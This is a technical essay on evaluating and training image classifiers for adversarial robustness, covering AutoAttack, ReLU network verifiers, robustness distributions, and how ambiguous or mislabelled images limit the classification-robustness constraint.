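Testing the constraint with a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces many overestimates of robustness to three weaknesses in how researchers used PGD: a fixed step size, the cross-entropy loss, and reliance on a single kind of attack.

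Auto-PGD, which replaces the fixed step size with an adaptive one, starts with steps of length 2ε and checks progress at set checkpoints. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. The user chooses only the number of steps.

The gradient of cross-entropy can vanish when the network is very confident. Suppose the scores are 3,000 for the true class and 2,000 and 1,000 for two others. Softmax gives the second class a probability of about e^−1000, which a computer stores as zero. The gradient is then zero too, and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by 1,000 would restore the gradient without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein saw this in a published CIFAR-10 network, where PGD was ineffective until they scaled down the scores.

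They therefore propose a loss that does not depend on scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(score of the true class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 3, 2 and 1, with the true class first, the DLR is −(3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = −0.5. It is also −0.5 for scores of 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000. It is positive only when another class has the highest score.

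The loss mattered more than the step size in their comparison of networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With cross-entropy, the average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. With DLR, the figures were 50.47% and 48.53%. (Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.)

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them:

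- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with a version of DLR that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 altered images.

The last attack is a useful safeguard because vanishing gradients don't affect it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points.

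Since AutoAttack needs no tuning, different groups can run the same test and compare their results. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard, RobustBench, which lists AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, so a stronger attack may still find violations that it misses. AutoAttack looks only for a change of class, so it tests CR. An attack on standard or Lipschitz robustness needs a loss built from that constraint.

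### What a verifier does

A verifier checks whether any point in the ball breaks the constraint. For CR, the query for a wrong class j combines the pixel limits of the ball, the equations of the network, and the condition that class j scores at least as high as class y. Any input that satisfies all three is a counterexample. If the verifier shows that no such input exists for any wrong class, it has proved CR for the image.

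Most of these conditions are linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, handles them well. The exceptions are the ReLUs, which have one linear piece for positive inputs and another for negative inputs. A verifier could split the problem into these two cases at every ReLU, but n ReLUs would give up to 2ⁿ combinations.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to avoid most of the splitting. The method, the forerunner of Marabou, gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits the problem into the two cases only when the same ReLU keeps needing repairs. It also tightens the bounds on each variable as it goes, which often shows that a ReLU can be in only one case. Albarghouthi notes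 that the worst case is still exponential, but delaying the splits has worked well in practice.

A proof by cases can verify the two-class network for which interval bounds were too loose. Its internal values h₁ and h₂ both equal max(0, x), class A scores h₁ + 0.1 and class B scores h₂. The input x ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, so each ReLU can be on or off. If x is positive, h₁ and h₂ both equal x and A leads by 0.1. If x is negative, both are zero and A again leads by 0.1. One ReLU can be on while the other is off only at x = 0, where the lead is the same. A therefore scores higher than B in every case, which proves that the network predicts A over the whole range.

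Earlier tools could handle only very small networks, but Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Later verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, which won the yearly verification competition from 2021 to 2023, compute bounds over the whole region on graphics processors and split it only where the bounds are too loose. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) describe Marabou as still one of the most general tools, but they needed a workaround for Lipschitz robustness because Marabou did not directly support properties that compare two outputs of the same network.

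### Why verification is hard in the worst case

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, by running the network on it once, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. Katz and colleagues show this by translating a classic hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find true or false values that satisfy every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can compute the value of this clause:

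1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The result is 0 if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and 1 for every other combination of 0s and 1s. A network can add up these values for all m clauses, and the sum reaches m only if every clause is true.

This fails if inputs can lie between 0 and 1, because setting every variable to 0.5 would make every clause equal 1. Katz and colleagues add a term for each variable to exclude such inputs. Their printed term, max(0, e − a) + max(0, a − 1 + e) for a small number e, excludes nothing, because it stays within its permitted range for every a from 0 to 1. The term a − max(0, 2a − 1) works instead, because it is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

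With that repair, the argument applies to CR. Let class A have a constant score of m, and let class B's score be the sum of the clause values minus the new terms. B can match A only if every clause is true and every input is exactly 0 or 1. Let the image have every pixel at 0.5 and the label A, and let ε = 0.5 under ℓ∞, so the ball contains every valid input. CR then fails exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was always fast could be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

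The result concerns the worst case, and many real queries are much easier, but it helps explain why verifiers often time out on larger networks. An image on which the verifier times out counts as neither proved nor refuted. If a verifier proves CR for 40 of 100 images, refutes it for 35 and times out on 25, the network satisfies the constraint on between 40% and 65% of the images.

### The case study on clothing and traffic signs

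Casadio and colleagues applied their measures to two datasets with ten classes each. Fashion-MNIST has greyscale pictures of clothing at 28 by 28 pixels, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The other dataset was a reduced version of GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The reduced version has 12,660 training and 4,170 test images at 48 by 48 pixels. They set ε = 0.1 under the ℓ∞ norm.

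The main networks had one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs. The networks used for verification had only 30, which reduces the worst case from about 10^30 combinations of active and inactive ReLUs to about a billion. Marabou checked 200 test images for each network. The table gives the percentage of these images for which each constraint held, with δ = 10 for SR.

| Training | Fashion: CR | Fashion: SR | GTSRB: CR | GTSRB: SR |
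|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (baseline) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| SCR loss | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| SR loss | 2.0 | 65.8 | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| LR loss | 34.0 | 100.0 | 4.5 | 97.0 |

Casadio and colleagues take the second row as evidence that training with SCR slightly improves CR. But the increase from 1.5% to 2.0% of 200 images is one image, from three to four, and the count on GTSRB also rose by one, from one to two. Differences this small could easily be chance.

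There is little theoretical reason to expect more, because the proof that SCR implies CR does not cover networks like these, which output raw scores instead of probabilities. The threshold of 0.52 is also low for scores that range from −100 to 100. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether SCR enforces CR.

The LR-trained networks did much better, satisfying CR at 68 Fashion-MNIST images and nine GTSRB images. CR still failed at two thirds of the Fashion-MNIST images and more than 95% of the GTSRB images.

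Satisfying SR did not reliably predict satisfying CR. On Fashion-MNIST, the SR-trained network satisfied SR for 65.8% of the images but CR for only 2.0%. With δ = 10, SR guarantees CR only when the true class leads by more than 2δ, or 20.

No network satisfied LR at any image, not even the networks trained for it. The LR constraint is ten times tighter than the SR constraint at the edge of the ball. It also has to hold for arbitrarily small perturbations, where the permitted change in the network's output shrinks towards zero.

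Random points almost always satisfied the constraint, so Casadio and colleagues used PGD for the rest of the comparison. Under attack, adversarial training protected best against violations of SR and SCR, followed by training with the LR loss. They did not include an adversarially trained network in the verification table, so the study does not show how many images Marabou could have verified for such a network.

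For each training image, Casadio and colleagues added two copies from the ball, chosen either at random or with FGSM. On the small networks, both versions of this data augmentation gave less robustness than ordinary training. On an 18-layer convolutional network, augmentation improved on ordinary training but did worse than every method with a constraint loss. A larger network may have enough capacity to fit the extra copies, but the choice of points still limits what it learns about the ball.

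The limits on the scores could also have weakened the attacks. When a score reaches 100 or −100, small changes to the image no longer alter it, so its gradient is zero and PGD may stall. AutoAttack's gradient-free component would have been a useful check for this problem.

Clean accuracy, measured on the networks with 100 hidden ReLUs, changed much less than robustness did:

| Training | Fashion-MNIST | GTSRB |
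|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (baseline) | 88.2% | 92.4% |
| Augmentation, random | 88.6% | 92.8% |
| Augmentation, FGSM | 88.8% | 94.5% |
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 83.5% |
| SR loss | 88.2% | 93.3% |
| SCR loss | 88.1% | 91.9% |
| LR loss | 86.6% | 93.1% |

Augmentation did not lower clean accuracy on either dataset. Adversarial training lowered it by 3.1 points on clothing and 8.9 on traffic signs. Differences of less than a point are too small to rank the other methods. The LR loss looks like the best compromise here, but its advantage in the verification table comes from smaller networks, and Casadio and colleagues did not tune the constraint strengths to make the methods comparable.

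### A larger gain on MNIST

Flinkow and colleagues (2025) report a much larger improvement from constraint training. They trained a simple convolutional network on MNIST to satisfy SR with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, using either DL2 or a fuzzy logic, which represents truth as a number between 0 and 1. Their attack took 20 PGD steps from each of 30 random starts.

| Measure | Ordinary (baseline) | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
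|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.30% | 96.96% | 86.27% |
| Constraint accuracy | 85.64% | 98.08% | 99.15% |
| Constraint security | 0.49% | 92.38% | 92.18% |

DL2 raised constraint security from 0.49% to 92.38% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.34 points. The baseline column also shows that random testing can miss many violations, since about six in seven random points satisfied the constraint but the attack broke it for nearly every image.

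A network can satisfy SR at an image it misclassifies, so the 92.38% is not a robust accuracy. The fuzzy-logic network, for example, has almost the same constraint security as the DL2 network but misclassifies nearly 14% of clean images. Testing for CR calls for a separate attack that tries to change the predicted class.

The figures may be slightly optimistic because Flinkow and colleagues picked the best of the last ten epochs using results on the test set, and tested with the same kind of attack that they used in training. The gain is far too large for the choice of epoch to explain. However, they did not verify the networks, so it remains unknown how many images satisfy the constraint throughout the ball.

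### The largest verified radius for each image

All three measures depend on one chosen radius. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, instead estimate how large the ball around each image can become before CR fails:

ε*(x̂) = the largest ε for which CR(ε, x̂) holds

Bosman and colleagues call this number the critical ε, and its distribution over a dataset the robustness distribution. Constraint satisfaction at radius 0.02 is the share of images with a critical ε of at least 0.02, so one distribution gives the constraint satisfaction at every radius. They leave out images that the network misclassifies before any perturbation.

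A verifier can find the critical ε by binary search, because a network that satisfies CR at one radius also satisfies it at every smaller one. Bosman and colleagues searched 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399, in steps of 0.002. If the verifier proves CR at 0.003 and finds a counterexample at 0.005, the critical ε lies between the two, and they record 0.003. If it times out at 0.005 and finds a counterexample only at 0.007, they still record 0.003, but the critical ε could lie anywhere between 0.003 and 0.007, a range twice as wide.

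Eight queries would be enough to search 200 radii if every query succeeded. With time-outs and memory errors, the search took almost 13 queries per image on average. Running two queries at once cut the average waiting time per image from 2.7 hours to 1.9 hours, because a proof at the larger radius makes the query at the smaller radius unnecessary.

They tested 12 ordinarily trained MNIST networks on 100 training and 100 test images each. On the test images, the average recorded radius ranged from 0.027 to 0.068, far below the customary radius of 0.3. Which network looks best depends on the radius, as two of them show on the training images:

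| Network | CR at 0.012 | CR at 0.04 | Average recorded radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| net | 100% | 49% | 0.042 |
| relu_4_1024 | 93% | 66% | 0.073 |

The first network is the better choice for an engineer who expects very small disturbances, and the second is better for larger ones. Testing at only one of the two radii would not have shown that the choice depends on the size of the disturbance.

Adversarial training shifted the whole distribution of radii upward. For relu_4_1024, the average radius on training images rose from 0.073 to 0.244 with FGSM at radius 0.2, and to 0.290 with PGD at radius 0.3. These averages overstate PGD's advantage because they omit misclassified images. The FGSM-trained network classified 97 of the 100 images correctly, and the PGD-trained network only 85. Counting each misclassified image as a radius of zero lowers the averages to about 0.237 and 0.247, which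 removes most of PGD's advantage.

For harder datasets, the uncertainty in the recorded radius can exceed the radius itself. One PGD-trained network for GTSRB had an average recorded radius of 0.015 on test images, but the nearest known counterexample was on average 0.029 beyond that radius. For a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the verifier could not resolve any queries for 62% of the images. Attacks are still the main source of information about such networks.

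**How many images to check.** A robustness distribution takes many hours to compute, so it helps to use as few images as will give a reliable result. *Robustness Margin*, by Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, reduces the distribution to one number, the margin, which is the radius at which only a small share σ of correctly classified images fails. With σ = 0.05, a margin of 0.01 means that 95% of these images have a critical ε of at least 0.01. In the paper's tests with three MNIST networks, a reliable comparison took at least 200 images, or about 100 if the critical ε values were assumed to follow a log-normal distribution.

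That assumption fits reasonably well at small sample sizes. Bosman and colleagues could not reject it for 11 of their 12 networks with about 100 images each. With 400 images, the statistical test no longer supported it. They attribute this to how the test behaves on large samples of rounded values, but it is safer to check 200 images and do without the assumption.

The distributions also help to find unusual images. Bosman and colleagues compared how different networks ranked the same images by critical ε. The average correlation was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some images are therefore easy to push across the decision boundary in many networks, which suggests that this is partly due to the images themselves.

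### A checking procedure

The cheap tests should come first, because each image they refute is one that the verifier can skip.

1. Fix the metric, the radius and at least 200 test images before looking at any results. Measure clean accuracy, and count misclassified images as failures of CR.
2. Test random points in each ball. Frequent violations at this stage often point to a mistake in the units or the labels.
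3. Run AutoAttack. Then repeat the attack with ε = 1 under ℓ∞, where the ball contains every valid image. Robust accuracy should fall to about zero, and if it doesn't, the attack is not working.
4. Run a verifier on the images that survive. Report how many it proves, refutes and leaves undecided, and run each counterexample through the network that will be used in practice, since rounding can change a close result.
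5. If time allows, estimate the critical ε for each image, and look at the images with the smallest values.

The results can then guide the next round of training:

| Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Random points comply, but AutoAttack succeeds on most images | Training did not enforce CR | Train on attacked images |
| Accuracy is high under PGD but much lower under AutoAttack | PGD is too weak or its gradients vanish | Trust the lower figure and strengthen the training attack |
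| Most images survive AutoAttack, but the verifier times out | The network may be robust but is too hard to verify | Use a smaller network or certified training |
| SR holds at many images and CR at few | δ is too large, or the network is stable but wrong | Reduce δ or train on CR directly |
| The same few images fail in several networks | The images may lie close to the border between two classes | Ask people to check the images and their labels |

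In the last case, a larger training weight on the constraint could make matters worse, because the network's change of prediction inside the ball may be correct.

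## Why ambiguous images defeat the constraint

Classification robustness (CR) extends the label of a training image to every image within ε of it. That makes sense only if the correct label stays the same over that distance. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, make the limit explicit. For an image x̂ with the correct label y, it is the size of the smallest perturbation that turns x̂ into an image of another class:

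d(x̂) = min |δ| such that the correct label of x̂ + δ is a class other than y

CR assumes that ε < d(x̂) for every training image, meaning that each image lies farther than ε from the true boundary, where the correct class changes. The formula for CR does not include this condition, and a training program has no labels to check it with.

Ambiguous images can defeat the constraint in three ways. Two training images with different labels may be so close together that no classifier can satisfy classification robustness (CR) at both. An image may lie so close to the true boundary that satisfying CR there means misclassifying other images. Or an image's label may be in doubt.

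None of this happens if the classes are far enough apart. Yang and colleagues prove that one classifier can be perfectly accurate and satisfy CR at every image if any two images from different classes lie more than 2ε apart. This condition must hold for all images that can occur, not only the training set. (They write "at least", but at exactly 2ε the ε-balls around the two images share a point.) Their classifier assigns each input to the class of the nearest possible image. An input within ε of an image of class y is more than 2ε − ε = ε away from every image of any other class, so the classifier predicts y throughout the ball.

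### Training images that contradict each other

Suppose that two training images, x₁ with label A and x₂ with label B, lie at most 2ε apart. Let m = (x₁ + x₂)/2 be their midpoint, the image obtained by averaging them pixel by pixel. Its distance from x₁ is:

|m − x₁| = |x₂ − x₁| / 2 ≤ ε

Its distance from x₂ is the same, so m lies in both balls. CR at x₁ requires the classifier to predict A for m, and CR at x₂ requires it to predict B. A classifier predicts only one class for each input, so it violates at least one of these constraints, regardless of its size or training time.

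The proof works for any norm, including ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. It does not work for perceptual distances such as LPIPS, under which the midpoint may be far from both images. Restricting the ball to valid pixel values does not exclude the midpoint, since the average of two values between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1.

A training program does not report such a contradiction, so the engineer sees only that the loss stops falling. With cross-entropy, the average loss at m is lowest when the network gives each label a probability of one half, and that minimum is log 2, or about 0.69.

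When many balls overlap, it is harder to work out how many constraints a classifier can satisfy. For two classes, *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) represents the problem as a graph that links differently labelled points whose balls intersect. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends this to more classes by linking every group of differently labelled images whose balls share a point. The probabilities that a classifier assigns to those images' labels at the shared point can add up to at most 1. Combining these limits gives an upper bound on the robust accuracy of any classifier on the dataset.

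Overlaps among three balls can matter as well as overlaps between two. If three equally common images come from different classes and their balls all share a point, no classifier can exceed a robust accuracy of one third. If each pair of balls overlaps but no point lies in all three, a deterministic classifier can still satisfy CR at only one image. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels in each overlap does better, because it labels each image correctly half the time even at the worst point in its ball.

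### Balls that cross the true boundary

In a simple example, inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, the correct label is A below 0.5 and B from 0.5 upwards, and ε = 0.05. A training point at 0.48 is correctly labelled A. The ε-ball around it runs from 0.43 to 0.53, so classification robustness requires the classifier to predict A for inputs from 0.50 to 0.53, even though their correct label is B.

| Training points | CR requires A on | CR requires B on | Can a classifier comply? |
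|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (A) and 0.60 (B) | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.55 to 0.65 | Yes, with no mistakes |
| 0.48 (A) and 0.60 (B) | 0.43 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.65 | Yes, but it misclassifies 0.50 to 0.53 |
| 0.48 (A) and 0.55 (B) | 0.43 to 0.53 | 0.50 to 0.60 | No, the requirements conflict from 0.50 to 0.53 |

All the labels in the table are correct. The points in the last row are 0.07 apart, which is less than 2ε, so their midpoint, 0.515, would need both labels.

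The middle row is harder to detect in practice. An engineer can find contradictory training images by measuring the distances between them, but here the points are 0.12 apart, more than 2ε. A classifier that switches from A to B at 0.54 classifies both points correctly and satisfies CR at both. Constraint satisfaction, constraint security and constraint accuracy on these points are all 100%. The errors appear only when an input such as 0.51 arrives with its correct label.

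*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) gives an example from CIFAR-10 in which the ball around one training image of a bird contains images of deer that are not in the training set. A network can satisfy CR at the bird, but only by misclassifying those deer. The paper calls the constraints infeasible because the balls around images of different classes overlap, but this example doesn't show infeasibility.

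Even a correct proof of CR can guarantee wrong answers. Tramèr and colleagues tested an MNIST network with a proof of CR at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4 for 87% of the test images. They altered test images within that radius, trying to make people see a different digit. On the images they altered by hand, the network's labels matched human labels only 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. For images covered by the proof, the network kept the original label, as guaranteed, even where people now saw another digit.

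A radius of 0.4 is unusually large, and Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks were robust over such distances. The problem also appears at the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, where Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of 2,629 successful attack images no longer clearly showed the labelled class.

A better distance metric would reduce the problem but is unlikely to remove it. The ideal metric would always place an image closer to others of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues point out that building this metric is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone with such a metric could classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled image.

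### Labels that are uncertain or wrong

In the line example, every input has one correct label, but a real image can lack the information needed to determine its label. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, show a photograph of an animal that looks like a cat but could be a dog seen from behind. If a dataset contains two copies of such a picture, one labelled "cat" and one labelled "dog", the constraints for the two copies contradict each other at every radius, including zero.

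Ambiguous images make some error unavoidable, even without perturbations. Suppose that 10% of the images in a collection are ambiguous, and that each of these has a 70% chance of being labeled 7 and a 30% chance of being labeled 9. A classifier does best by predicting 7 for all of them, which gives an error rate of 3% over the whole collection. Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error.

Zhang and Sun prove that the robust error rate must be higher still, at least 10% in this example. They count a classifier as robust at an image only if its prediction matches every label that could occur there. CR is less strict because it uses only the recorded label. A classifier that predicts 7 throughout the ball satisfies CR at the unclear images labelled 7 and fails at those labelled 9, so the unavoidable failure rate is 3%. Zhang and Sun acknowledge that certified accuracy as usually measured,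 which also relies on the recorded label, can exceed their stricter limit.

A labelling mistake also puts an image in conflict with its correctly labelled neighbours. If an annotator mislabels the point at 0.30 on the line as B, CR requires the classifier to output B from 0.25 to 0.35, which contradicts the constraint at every correctly labelled training point from 0.20 to 0.40.

The attack can also turn an image with a clear label into an ambiguous one. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) notes that adversarial training gives the perturbed image the original label, although the perturbation may have made the image less clear. If each perturbed image has only a 90% chance of still showing its original class, the copied labels are about as unreliable as those in a dataset where 10% are wrong. In the paper's analysis, this noise increases with the radius while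 the radius is small, and is worse when the original labels are less certain.

Dong and colleagues use this to explain robust overfitting, in which a network's accuracy under attack on test images starts to fall partway through adversarial training. They added adversarial perturbations of radius 16/255 to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, then trained a network on these fixed images in the ordinary way. The network clearly overfitted, but it did not when trained on the original images or on images with much larger random noise. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because adversarial perturbations differ from random noise in other ways. For example, they contain patterns tailored to a network, which another network could learn.

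### When enforcing CR lowers accuracy

Even if every label is correct and a perfectly accurate classifier exists, a less accurate classifier may satisfy CR most often. For example, suppose 80% of the data on the line is spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, with label A, and 20% is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, with label B. The radius is still 0.05.

A classifier that switches from A to B at 0.50 makes no mistakes, but it violates CR at every point within 0.05 of the switch. They are a tenth of each class, which is 8% of the data from A and 2% from B. If the switch moves up to 0.55, the violations in A disappear, but those in B now run from 0.50 to 0.60, which is 4% of the data. The classifier also misclassifies the points from 0.50 to 0.55, which are 2% of the data but a tenth of class B.

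| Data | Switch at | Clean accuracy | Violations in A | Violations in B | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% A, 20% B | 0.50 | 100% | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| 80% A, 20% B | 0.55 | 98% | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.50 | 100% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.55 | 95% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

Moving the switch reduces violations in the first case because A is four times as dense as B near the border, so each step removes four violations for every one it adds. With equal densities, each step adds as many violations as it removes, so moving away from the accurate classifier does not reduce violations. The same points are ambiguous in both cases, so ambiguity alone need not reduce accuracy.

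The density of the classes near the border matters, not their overall size. If the two classes are equally common but A is packed between 0.4 and 0.5, A is five times as dense as B at the border. Moving the switch to 0.55 then cuts violations from 30% to 10% of the data and lowers clean accuracy by 5 points.

In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020), Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues prove a similar result for two classes that follow bell curves of the same width. If the classes are equally common, the most accurate classifier also has the highest robust accuracy. If one is rarer, the best boundary for robustness moves towards the rarer class, and no classifier is best on both measures, however much training data is used.

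In one of their examples, the common class is centred at −1 and the rare class, with 20% of the data, at 1. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and ε is 0.5. Their formulas put the most accurate threshold at about 0.69 and the most robust one at about 1.39, beyond the centre of the rare class. Moving from the first to the second lowers the share of CR violations from 20.8% to 18.6% but raises the clean error rate from 11.2% to 13.7%. The harm to the rare class is much larger than this average increase, because the share of the class that the classifier recognises drops from 62% to 35%.

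Optimizing for robust accuracy can even remove a class from a classifier's predictions. Dobriban and colleagues describe three overlapping classes in a row, with 35%, 30% and 35% of the data. The most accurate classifier predicts the middle class on a central interval. But a classifier that never predicts the middle class can have higher robust accuracy, because it has one boundary instead of two.

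Zhang and Sun explain the loss of accuracy differently. In their account, CR blurs the data by spreading each point's label over its ball. They prove that blurring cannot lower the Bayes error. In the 80/20 example, it raises the Bayes error from zero to 1.6%, because the two labels mix between 0.45 and 0.55. They conclude that robust training fits a classifier to the blurred data and that accuracy inevitably falls.

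The line example contradicts both conclusions. The best switching point for the blurred 80/20 data is 0.53, where 6.4% of the original points violate CR, compared with 4% at 0.55. Uniform blurring corresponds to training on random points in the ball, whereas CR depends on the worst point. With equal densities, the best switching point for the blurred data stays at 0.50, and clean accuracy does not fall. Zhang and Sun's proof does prove a weaker claim, that the best possible robust accuracy cannot exceed the best possible clean accuracy.

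The distance the boundary needs to move is also limited. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the most accurate boundary between two classes with the most robust one. The two are at most a constant times ε apart if the accurate boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε apart if it has corners. The result assumes that the more likely class gains a clear lead with distance from the boundary. The line example has abrupt jumps in density, which the theorem does not allow, but its boundary moves by exactly ε.

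An earlier bound by two of the same authors was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that expression is about 0.999, so the bound is almost uninformative for images. In the new bound, the exponent of ε does not depend on d, but the bound describes the best classifier possible with unlimited data. For CIFAR-10, the finite-data version would require a number of training images thousands of digits long. The theorem therefore shows that a small radius need not cause a large loss of accuracy, but it does not show that a network trained on a real dataset will avoid one.

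### A 7 that resembles a 9

Casadio and colleagues compare the hard-to-read 7 from the earlier examples with a clear one, which the network classifies as a 7 with probability 0.85. As before, standard robustness (SR) lets the outputs move by at most δ = 0.1, and the rest of the probability goes to 9.

| Image | Probability of 7 before and after the perturbation | CR | SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 7 | 0.85 → 0.83 | satisfied | satisfied |
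| Clear 7 | 0.85 → 0.45 | violated | violated |
| Unclear 7 | 0.51 → 0.91 | satisfied | violated |
| Unclear 7 | 0.51 → 0.49 | violated | satisfied |

The two constraints give the same result for the clear digit but different results for the unclear one. The jump to 0.91 satisfies CR and the drift to 0.49 violates it, and Casadio and colleagues consider both results wrong. In their view, a little noise should not make a network nearly certain about an unclear digit, and a tiny change in its scores is desirable.

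A jump in probability is unjustified if the perturbation is meaningless noise. But if the perturbation happens to complete a missing stroke, a higher probability may be justified, and SR would wrongly penalise it.

The drift is less clear-cut. A program that reads the amounts on cheques acts on the predicted digit, not on its probability, so a drop in the probability of a 7 from 0.51 to 0.49 could turn 700 into 900. If the perturbed digit is still a 7, CR correctly counts this as an error and SR does not, but if the digit has become a 9, CR penalises the right answer. If people cannot tell which digit it is, neither prediction is safe to act on, and forcing the network to keep predicting 7 does not make that prediction safe.

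SR avoids the contradiction between nearby training images. On the line, a classifier's probability of A can fall steadily from 1 at 0.25 to 0 at 0.75. This probability is 0.54 at the training point 0.48 and 0.40 at the training point 0.55, so the classifier gets both right. Moving by 0.05 changes the probabilities by at most 0.1, so SR holds at both points with δ = 0.1, whereas no classifier can satisfy CR at both.

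### Whether to avoid CR

Casadio and colleagues advise engineers to avoid both CR and strong classification robustness (SCR) because they can lead to inconsistent requirements. With a threshold above 0.5, SCR would require each of two labels to have more than half the probability at the midpoint of two contradictory images.

The advice goes too far as a general rule. Casadio and colleagues themselves rate CR as the easiest of their four constraints to interpret, because it has no second number to choose. An engineer can explain to a customer that no change below a certain size will alter the reading of a traffic sign. Explaining why the outputs may move by 0.1 but not 0.2 is much harder. Casadio and colleagues consider Lipschitz robustness the most desirable constraint, but they rate it the least interpretable because someone must decide how far probabilities should move for each unit of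 distance between images.

CR also suits data with clear labels and well-separated classes. Casadio and colleagues accept that CR's assumption is usually valid, because most datasets give each image a single label instead of a set of probabilities. This is weak evidence, since annotators record a single label even for a barely readable 7, so the labels don't show how close an image is to the true boundary. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured are better evidence. They show that contradictory pairs are rare in standard datasets at the usual radii, but they do not rule out balls that cross the true boundary.

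Casadio and colleagues did not test the advice in their experiments either, because they did not use CR as a loss or compare ambiguous images with clear ones. Switching to SR also has a drawback, because their SR-trained clothing classifier satisfied SR far more often than CR and so gave little assurance that the predicted class would stay correct.

The case against CR is strongest for tasks such as reading poor handwriting, where many images have no clear label. For traffic signs photographed at close range, the assumption is much safer, and CR specifies what users need more directly than the alternatives do. In a mixed dataset, it makes sense to keep CR for the clear images and relax it for the doubtful ones. This may reduce robustness only slightly, since *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that weakening the perturbations on images near the network's decision boundary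 hardly affected robustness and could improve clean accuracy.

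## How often ambiguity occurs and what the constraint costs in accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether ambiguous images are common enough to matter. Yang and colleagues measured standard image datasets and concluded that the classes lie far enough apart for one classifier to be both accurate and robust. Balaji and colleagues hold that at 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10, the balls around images of different classes overlap, so enforcing classification robustness (CR) everywhere must reduce accuracy. Both can be right, because Yang and colleagues measured only images in the datasets, and the overlap involves images that the datasets don't contain.

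### How far apart the classes are

For each training image and each test image, Yang and colleagues searched the training set for the closest image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ metric. The table gives the smallest distances. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet merges some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones, such as "dog" and "fish". The CIFAR-100 row comes from Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), who repeated the measurements in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*.

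| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Half the first distance | Typical ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.368 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.067 | 0.114 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

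Balls of radius ε around differently labelled training images do not overlap if ε is less than half the smallest distance between such images. All five datasets meet this condition, though CIFAR-100 only narrowly. The table uses a radius of 0.1 for MNIST. The usual radius of 0.3 would also meet the condition, but 0.4 would not.

Yang and colleagues excluded a few images before taking these minimums. SVHN contained one image twice with different labels and another that was mostly noise. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. Because of its duplicate, the original SVHN training set fails the test, strictly speaking, but the problem affected only three of its 73,257 images.

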